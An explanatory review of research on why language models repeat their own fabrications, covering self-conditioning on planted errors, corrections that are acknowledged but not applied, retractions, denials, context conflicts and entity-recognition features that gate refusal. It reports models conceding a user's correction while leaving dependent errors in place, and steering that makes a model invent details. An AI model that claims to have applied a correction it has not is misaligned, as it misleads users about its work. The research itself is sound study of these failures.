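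A single wrong answer has the same effect. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the context, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, then asked the question again without correcting it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 38% of their performance on geometry problems and 40% on programming problems, though the tests were small, with 43 geometry problems and 50 programming problems. Smaller open models also did worse on multiple-choice questions, even when the researchers had picked the wrong option at random. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

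Labelling a mistake as a mistake does not fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried to solve problems with a failed draft in their context. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The researchers wrote each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. By this measure, new attempts stayed noticeably closer to the failed draft. In the wider tests, models generally remained biased towards a draft's errors even when the prompt said that the draft was incorrect, though frontier models were less affected than small open ones. A user who writes "that is wrong" leaves a model in much the same position, because its context then contains a labelled error but no correct answer.

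### Measuring what happens after a fabrication

Experiments with planted errors show that self-conditioning can happen, but not how much it contributes to the fabrications a model produces on its own. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to measure this by comparing a model, word by word, with a stronger one. The stronger model, which Chakrabarti calls an "oracle", is only a larger language model and can also be wrong.

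At each point in the text, both models give a probability to every possible next token *x*. Their disagreement about a token is

δ(*x*) = log p_M(*x*) − log p_O(*x*),

where p_M is the probability from the model under study and p_O the probability from the oracle. A positive δ means that the model rates the token more highly than the oracle does. The table works this out for the treaty's date, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

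| Year | Model | Oracle | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 60% | 90% | −0.41 |
| 1997 | 30% | 5% | 1.79 |
| 2001 | 10% | 5% | 0.69 |

Averaging δ, with each year weighted by the model's own probability, gives 0.36. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Chakrabarti calls it the bias. The spread of δ around the average, measured as its variance, is the risk. The two add up to the average squared disagreement:

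E[δ²] = KL² + Var[δ], or bias squared plus risk.

In the example, bias squared is 0.13 and risk is 0.98. The two models differ little on average, but the gap between them depends heavily on which year the software draws. Once it has drawn 1997, the gap is fixed in the context and no longer depends on chance. Chakrabarti describes this as turning risk into bias.

The bias equals the risk, which is the average surprisal of the model's choices under the oracle's probabilities (1.26 in the example), minus the entropy of the model's probabilities (0.90), which measures the model's uncertainty. Since the risk depends on the oracle's probabilities, Chakrabarti concludes that the model has no access to it. That is true of the model's output probabilities, but only because Chakrabarti defined risk using the oracle's. The formula does not rule out some other signal inside the model that tends to rise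 with the risk.

Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write long answers to factual prompts. Claude then split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. The table shows how often a claim lacked support, depending on whether the previous claim had it. It covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which removes topics the model knew nothing about. Model size is in billions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

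| Model size | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the second percentage divided by the first. It rises steadily with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models. The underlying percentages are less alarming, because an unsupported claim adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of another in every model from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio grows because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. Even after an unsupported claim, the largest model in the table makes fewer errors than the smallest.

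Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same thing. A model that knows a scientist's field but nothing about her childhood may get her birthplace and her school wrong one after the other, without the first error causing the second. Such gaps remain even after excluding topics the model knows nothing about, so the relative risk probably overstates self-conditioning somewhat.

Chakrabarti also tracked the models' uncertainty through the first unsupported claim in each answer. Entropy jumped as the claim began, then lost half of that rise in less than one token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.57 to 1.39 and settled at 0.63. Once the model has written "1997", the next few words are easy to predict, so entropy falls even though the claim is unsupported. The risk, expressed as a standard deviation, took between 3.4 and 4.6 tokens to lose half of its rise. That is still only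 a few words, so it cannot by itself explain an error that returns two paragraphs or two turns later. For that to happen, the false statement itself has to keep influencing the text.

The quick return of confidence could be a problem for methods that detect fabrication by looking for uncertainty. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use, was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another one than for the first unsupported claim in a run. But this difference could also come from how the entropy was measured. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 fresh answers to the same prompt, sorting them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If none of the 25 mentions some minor detail, they are all sorted as "neither" and the entropy is zero.

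### Reducing the risk

The best evidence that risk causes later fabrications comes from an experiment in which Chakrabarti changed it. The oracle ran alongside the model. When the model gave unusually little probability to the token that the oracle preferred, the software adjusted the model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. It replaced them with

q(*x*) ∝ p_M(*x*) · exp(−λ(δ(*x*) − μ)² + νδ(*x*)),

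where μ is the bias before the change. The term with λ makes tokens less likely the further their δ lies from the average, which reduces the risk. The software sets ν so that the bias stays exactly the same.

Halving the risk is different from giving the model the oracle's answer. In the treaty example, it would cut the probability of 1997 from 30% to about 10%, but also cut 1999 from 60% to 40% and make 2001 the most likely year. A real model has many more tokens to choose from, so the side effects need not be this bad.

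In six models from three families, the adjustment reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by between 35% and 74%. The share fell from 22% to 9% in Qwen3-14B, for example, and from 61% to 39% in OLMo-3-7B. The answers kept roughly the same length and number of claims. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, increasing the risk instead of reducing it brought little or no improvement, so interfering with the text was not enough by itself to produce the benefit.

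Chakrabarti rightly describes these figures as a ceiling. The method needs a stronger model running at the same time, and anyone who has one could use it to write the answer instead. The software also gets the location of the problem from the oracle, and that information may account for part of the benefit. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and for four of the six models those results came from only about 20 answers.

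A second version of the experiment adjusted the probabilities only between one unsupported claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was false, so sampling again without the adjustment would also have produced some true claims.

The study covered only single answers from models that did not reason before writing. It therefore cannot show whether an error carries over from one reply to the next, or what happens when a user objects in between.

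### Errors that carry over between turns

*HalluHard* uses conversations, though nobody in them points out an error. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question that builds on the conversation, so the tested model replies three times in all. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge checks whether the source exists and whether its text supports the claim.

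In the three subjects that require citations, the error rate rose from turn to turn. The researchers attribute this to self-conditioning, partly because the models kept repeating the same false references. In the questions about research papers, the share of false references from a model's first reply that it later repeated ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166).

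A model could repeat a false reference without being influenced by its earlier reply. If its weights make an invented title likely for a topic, a second question on that topic may produce the title again, even in a new chat. Deleting the reference from the context before the follow-up would show whether the earlier reply had an effect, but the benchmark does not include that test. Repetition can explain only a small part of the rise, since at least four in five false references did not return. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because users who build on an answer tend to ask for more detail.

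In the programming conversations, however, errors became less frequent over the three turns. The researchers noticed that these conversations started with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function. The change in the questions apparently mattered more than any errors left in the context, which makes it harder to attribute the rise in errors in the other subjects to self-conditioning.

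Reasoning before replying had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 made errors in 46% of its claims without reasoning, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one across the four subjects. Models that reasoned more also cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make errors.

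Sinha and colleagues got a much clearer result. Their Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they reasoned first, even when every total in the history was wrong. The researchers noticed that the reasoning did not refer to the earlier totals. The results probably differ because a model adding numbers has everything it needs in the context and can redo the sum, whereas a model that has only partly memorized a court case cannot recover the citation by reasoning for longer.

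### Whether it matters who made the error

Nam and colleagues found that a user's wrong suggestion can also mislead a model, but other experiments suggest that models treat their own errors differently from those of others.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". In most versions they also included advice from a fictitious second model, along with its supposed accuracy. Inventing the adviser let them control whether it agreed or disagreed.

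Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Some of this difference is harmless, because a model that cannot see its answer has to choose again, and random token choice will sometimes give a different result. The difference was larger when the adviser disagreed, with Gemma changing its answer 39% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85% if it was hidden. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although that answer provided no new information about the city.

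The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The wording was nearly the same, so the attribution must have made the difference.

Simple copying does not explain the result. In a separate test, researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and changed the correct answer, when it was left in place, in 8.8%, so it was evidently still using the question. Even so, it kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time because the conversation showed that answer as its own.

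Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, similar to one psychologists have described in people. A simpler explanation would also fit. In most written conversations, speakers stand by what they have said, so a model that continues such text will tend to do the same.

The same model also gave too much weight to disagreement. If it is 80% confident in one of two answers and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other, its confidence should fall to 63% under Bayes' rule, the standard way of combining such evidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take its confidence down to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model affected its confidence by roughly the right amount.

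These two tendencies could explain why models seem to keep their answers in some tests of correction and give them up too easily in others. An earlier answer in the context makes the model more likely to keep it, while an objection moves the model away from that answer more than the evidence justifies. Whether the model keeps its error depends on which effect is stronger, and neither has much to do with whether the answer is true. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it cannot show whether a model that abandons a wrong answer would correct it or invent something else.

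*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested more directly whether models treat an error differently when it is in their own reply, by placing the same error either there or in the user's message. In the simplest case, the question asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the error was the statement that the answer is 3. One model corrected the statement and explained addition when it was in the user's message, but when the model's own reply began with the statement, the model added nothing after it.

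Tsui calls the difference a blind spot. To calculate it, Tsui divides the rate of correct final answers for the model's "own" errors by the rate for the user's errors, then subtracts the result from 1. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60 of 100 cases when the user made the error, and in 21 of 100 when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models had almost none, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with the user's.

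Models probably carry on from their errors largely because corrections are rare in their training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", in the example replies that developers use to train models. The typical example contained none in the sets for ordinary models, but 30 in one large set for reasoning models and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

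The errors in these tests were planted, and many were easy to spot. When Tsui used errors that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Zhang and colleagues' much higher figures of 67% and 87% come from a test that gave the models more help, by isolating the one false claim and asking about it directly. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" doesn't point the model to a specific claim in the way that "Is 13 a factor of 9,677?" does.

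Tsui's comparison also changes both who made the error and where it appears. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while the model's own error comes partway through a reply, where stopping to correct it is less common. When a user corrects a model in a chat, the error is the model's but the objection starts a new turn. The blind spot could therefore be smaller in that case, which Tsui did not measure.

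## Why a model can acknowledge a correction and not apply it

Suppose a model writes that countries signed the Montreal Convention in 1997 and that it took effect "six years later, in 2003". The user replies, "It was 1999." The model thanks the user and rewrites the passage to say that countries signed the treaty in 1999 and that it took effect six years later, in 2003. The model has corrected the year but not the interval, which should now be four years.

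Registering a correction, saying it is accepted, and applying it are three different things, but an apology can make them look like one. In this invented example, the model registered the correction, since 1999 appears in the new draft, and said it accepted it. But the old error remained in the answer, because removing it meant changing everything that depended on 1997. Lee's OLMo-2 had shown a similar gap between conceding a point and changing the answer.

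### Traces of a misread request

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a study from Meta, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used ambiguous requests to look for leftovers like the six years. In their opening example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, which has to say why a software rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes but keeps the boardroom tone, so the memo still presents the failure as a learning moment. Lin and colleagues call such traces "old-hypothesis contamination".

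In one study, two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received 290 writing, planning and coding tasks, with the same information presented in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own.

| Order of the information | Success, Pro | Success, Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

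Pro did 11.4 points worse when the ambiguous request came first than when it received everything at once. The middle row is a fairer comparison because only the order differs, and there the gap is 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 for Flash. Pro met the explicit constraints in the clarified request about 74% of the time in every order, which suggests it registered the clarification equally well each time and failed on things the constraints didn't state.

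Lin and colleagues do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that models are sensitive to where information appears in a prompt, whether or not it corrects anything. They also counted how often the models acknowledged a clarification and how often the models changed their work in response.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 |
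| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 |

In coding, the models acknowledged the clarification more often than they acted on it. The difference of 7.1 points is the smallest share of coding replies that can have conceded without revising, and the largest possible share is 13.6%, since the other replies all revised. In writing the gap runs the other way, so at least a tenth of the replies made the change without mentioning it. Across all tasks, Pro acknowledged slightly more often than it revised and Flash slightly less. Empty acknowledgement was therefore not a general habit of either model. (The contamination score is the judge's rating of how much of the old interpretation remains. It can exceed 1, so 0.213 does not mean 21.3% of answers.)

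Lin and colleagues think coding suffers most because an early assumption ends up in function names, data formats and the order of operations, which a local edit does not change. The six-year interval is a small example of this. But the coding tasks were also hard. When the ambiguous request came first, the models completed 24.4% of the coding tasks and 69.3% of the writing tasks. There is no matching breakdown for tasks given all at once, so some of the difference between coding and writing may be unrelated to the clarification.

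Software that summarises long conversations can make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of the summaries they examined turned an open question into a settled one. A note that "the user is preparing for a board meeting" would do this. Only 5% recorded the wrong interpretation. Using summaries in place of the full history raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. A summary that kept a disputed date but left out the dispute would do more damage, because nothing in the context would show that anyone had objected.

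### Telling a model to start again

If traces of the old interpretation cause some of the failures, an instruction to discard it should help. Lin and colleagues tested this with a "rollback", which told the model after the clarification to drop its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Contamination, the measure of those traces, fell from 0.100 to zero, and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. The test was small. The percentages would fit 40 trials per condition, which would make the gain four successes. Nearly three quarters of the answers still failed with no measurable trace of the old interpretation, so contamination explains at most some of the failures.

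Another small test compared ways of handling the ambiguity before it could cause errors. When models answered directly, they committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time and had a contamination score of 1.20. When they listed their assumptions first, these figures fell to 27.3% and 0.82. Asking the user a question first eliminated the wrong commitments, but the contamination score was still 0.40. Both figures were zero under a "two-phase" policy, in which the model resolved the ambiguity and then wrote the answer afresh. The groups seem to have been tiny, since 27.3% is three in eleven. Lin and colleagues present both tests as checks on the mechanism and warn against treating either as a general solution.

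These results apply only partly to fabrication. The user knows what they meant by a request, so once they have explained it, the model is unlikely to return to the board meeting. A false date is different because the weights that produced it have not changed, so a model that discards its draft and starts again may still write 1997. The two-phase policy also helps little with an invented court case, because it depends on the model detecting that something is unclear.

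Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested noticing a change and acting on it separately, using facts about the user. In one of their examples, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. They then ask three kinds of question:

- whether the old information still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?")
- a question that wrongly assumes it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day
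- a request that mentions neither fact, such as one for a commuting plan for the week

The best model was 55.2% accurate across 400 such scenarios, and models often found the newer information without acting on it. These scenarios are harder than an ordinary correction because nobody in them says outright that the old fact has changed, and the history can run to 150,000 tokens.

Models do better with ordinary user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a 2026 study of replies from real conversations, tested how well models fixed flawed replies with and without the user's feedback. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with feedback, compared with 70% without it. A small model resolved it in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without. So the large model usually applied the feedback, but the small one still failed nearly half the time.

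### Changing an answer without reworking it

A changed answer does not prove that a model has applied a correction either. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if no candidate had priority. In one case, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, because B has the highest score, so a changed answer would be wrong.

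Ten open models all answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer had to change but only 46.7% of the time when it had to stay the same. They seem to have dropped the answer because one reason for it was withdrawn. Letting them write a short explanation first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across this and three other sets of tasks.

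A model could make the same mistake with a citation. If a user points out that the source it gave for the date 1999 does not exist, the model should remove the source and keep the date, but it might change the date too. A test that includes only cases where the answer has to change would miss this mistake and overestimate the model's understanding.

Models can also fail to use evidence they already have. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examines a language model playing games whose rules it has to discover. In six of eight levels where one play went far worse than another, the model had found a useful rule and then misread or wrongly compared evidence in its own tool output. When the researchers returned to those moments and added a note stating the missed fact, the model's next step was more likely to match that of a successful play. Adding five sentences of advice to check its work did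 not have this effect.

That agrees with Tran's finding that supplying an answer works far better than saying one is wrong. But the benefit may not last. Over whole games, a package that combined such notes with other aids raised the average score from 18.84 to 19.19, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### Naming a falsehood in order to deny it

A user who writes "it was not 1997" puts another "1997" into the context. Recent use often makes a word more likely to recur, so the correction works only if the effect of "not" is stronger than the effect of repeating the date.

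Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured how well models take account of a denial. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", asked for the capital, and compared the probabilities of the false city and the right one. Then they changed "is" to "is not". The smallest Pythia model they tested, with 160 million parameters, gave the false city the higher probability for 96% of the prompts that affirmed it and 97% of those that denied it. For the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the rate fell from 51% to 9%, so the denial clearly affected its predictions.

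A denial can have less effect when other text separates it from the question. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters preferred the denied city for 9% of the prompts when the question came right after the denial, but for 64% when a paragraph about plant cells came in between. Pythia models date from 2023 and aren't trained as chat assistants, so these percentages can't be applied to current products.

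Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied Qwen2.5-7B, a model that does have such training. Rana asked it 2,500 questions while forbidding the natural answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The word's probability before it was forbidden mattered most. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

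The instruction did sometimes backfire, raising the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. In the failures, it more often lowered the probability too little. Among the words that were initially most probable, it lowered the probability by 90 percentage points in the successes and only 19 in the failures. Rana concludes that most failures are better described as suppression that never takes effect. If fabrications behave the same way, a denial should fail most often when the model gives the false answer a high probability to begin with, whether or not the user repeats that answer.

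People told not to think of a white bear may find the thought harder to avoid, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Researchers looked for this effect in language models in two studies and reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models 5,000 templated prompts that named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability of the forbidden word at the end of each prompt. It was generally higher soon after the instruction than after the longest filler, which they report as rebound. GPT-OSS-20B, the newest of the larger models they tested, showed little or no rebound.

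The comparison cannot isolate the effect of forbidding the word, because any word is more likely just after someone has used it. Mann and colleagues also ran prompts without the instruction, but these did not mention the word either. Showing that a ban makes a word more likely requires a comparison with a prompt that mentions the word without banning it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to this. They asked three models of seven or eight billion parameters to describe a scene, and told them to include a concept, told them to avoid it, or did not mention it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the concept was active. The concept was easiest to detect when the model had to include it, somewhat harder when the model had to avoid it, and much harder when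 the prompt never mentioned it. They did not consistently find the strong form of the white bear effect, in which the forbidden concept would be the easiest to detect.

The ban also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model whose text was analysed. The concept appeared by name in 10% of the descriptions when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The text drifted very slightly towards related ideas, such as safety planning when the forbidden subject was self-harm. A probe can show that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it to write the reply.

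Neither study tested corrections. Their prompts contained no false claim, no objection to one and no correct answer to replace it, and one study measured word probabilities in artificial text instead of replies. The studies give some reason to think that a denied falsehood stays available to a model, but no reason to think that denying it makes the model more likely to repeat it.

*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to testing whether telling models to correct false information can make them less accurate. It added false information to questions the models could otherwise answer and told the models to correct it, which they did in 48.25% of cases. The instruction lowered accuracy only in smaller models such as Llama 3.2 1B. In the others, it often didn't help enough.

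### When supplied evidence beats the weights

When a user supplies a different answer, the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested which one models follow on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model saw a statement giving a different answer, such as the name of the wrong director. In one version, the statement came with the question. In another, the model had already answered, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the supplied answer. The study classified subjects as obscure or well known by their Wikipedia page views.

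| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

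Every model was more resistant to correction after it had already answered, as we would expect from self-conditioning, although the wording of the user's message also differed. Telling Claude or GPT-5.5 what it had said, within a single message, had much less effect. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

If most fabrications concern obscure subjects, a model should usually adopt the answer a user supplies, right or wrong, at least in its next reply. Jeripity Venkata drew the statements at random from answers to similar questions, so nearly all of them were false, and the models adopted them anyway. Tran had found that a small open model also readily adopted what it was told, and these figures extend that finding to large commercial models.

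Instructions made a bigger difference than anything else Jeripity Venkata tried. When instructed to use only the supplied document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%.

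Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that models followed instructions less reliably. They told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge while showing it a passage. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage argued plausibly for another answer, and 71.8% when the argument was absurd. Models told to rely only on a passage also did worse when it contradicted their own knowledge. Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably arises because Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence, whereas Sun and colleagues used whole passages that argued for an answer. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, replacing a one-line false claim with a coherent passage made all 31 models follow it more often, and one Qwen3 model went from 39% to 97%.

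Evidence is much less effective when it must replace a practised method instead of a single fact. In one task, Jiang and colleagues had models multiply ordinary five-digit numbers as though they were written in base 16. After ten rounds of feedback, no model got more than 20% right, although both versions of Claude had become nearly perfect at normal multiplication. Some of the feedback was faulty, but the models also fell short of the target adjusted for those faults.

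Even on a simple fact, a model may follow the evidence in its prompt under one wording of a question but not another. Fouilhé and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that a country's capital was some other city. When they then asked "What is the capital?", the model favoured the supplied city almost every time. When they instead had it complete a sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the false statement again in the context, it favoured the capital it had learned in training 95% of the time. Their prompts were plain text without a chat format, so a chat assistant may be more consistent. If it isn't, it could accept a correction in one reply and return to its old answer a few questions later because the user phrased something differently.

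## Why removing one false answer often produces another

When a user rejects an answer without supplying the right one, the model has to choose from whatever else it might have written. Suppose a user asks who founded a little-known museum. The model would give one of three names, all of them wrong, or admit that it doesn't know. The user then writes, "It wasn't A." If this rules out A and changes nothing else, the probability of each remaining reply *x* becomes

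p(*x* | not A) = p(*x*) / (1 − p(A)).

The table applies this to two models, with made-up probabilities. Both assign the three names the same relative probabilities, but training has made the second model less likely to answer "I don't know".

| Reply | First model, before | First model, after "not A" | Second model, before | Second model, after "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
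| B | 20% | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 40% | 4% | 10% |

The denial doubles the first model's chance of answering that it doesn't know, but it still names a wrong founder 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the second model. If the user then rejects B, the first model names C a third of the time and the second three quarters of the time.

Denials eventually work in this example because the model runs out of names, but many questions have far more wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three separate attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. If a model spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates, ruling out one wrong date would raise its chance of being right from 1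 in 365 to 1 in 364.

Supplying the right answer can raise its probability far more than denying a wrong one does. Suppose the founder was D, to which the first model gave a probability of 0.1%. Denying A raises that to 0.2%. Writing "It was D" puts the name in the context, where the model can copy it, so D can become the most likely answer. This fits Tran's finding that stating the right answer repaired far more errors than denial did.

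Real models do not follow the formula exactly. A rejected answer can come back, and an objection may also change the relative likelihood of the other replies. The formula also doesn't explain why the model produces false names at all, or why it so rarely says "I don't know".

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues trace the false candidates to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can do this sorting if we treat the statements it finds probable as valid and the rest as false. The researchers prove that

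error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements and δ is a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns. But a person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so if the date was not in the training data, the model can only guess. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in training, because that share indicates how many others the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about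 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data contained no errors.

This limit applies to pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues do not think fabrication is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate.

Invented citations fit the theory less well. Publications tend to appear many times, on authors' websites and in other papers' reference lists, so a model should have seen few of them only once. Yet citations are a well-known source of fabrications. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. A model could therefore have read the right citation many times and still fail to reproduce it.

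### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model that lacks a fact could still decline to answer, and researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether it does. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that distinguished known entities from unknown ones.

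They found some features that worked across all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These features came from the pretrained model, before Google trained it to chat or to decline questions it could not answer.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affected behaviour by changing them in the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the change. The changes were large, about twice the size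 of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment therefore shows that the features can control refusal, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

The features also affected how the model looked up facts. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, normally carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to known names too.

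Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), they replaced part of the model with a more interpretable approximation and traced how its features influenced one another. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their finding that the model refuses by default and that "known entity" features suppress the refusal. On this account, the model answers a question about Michael Jordan only if his name suppresses the default refusal.

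Lindsey and colleagues test such diagrams by changing features in the original model. In one example, the task was to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They report that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The refusal circuit is therefore good evidence of one way that Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an answer or a refusal, but the mechanism may differ for other prompts.

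The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model does not know the answer. Adam Kalai's dissertation may be a similar case. When Kalai and colleagues asked for its title, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

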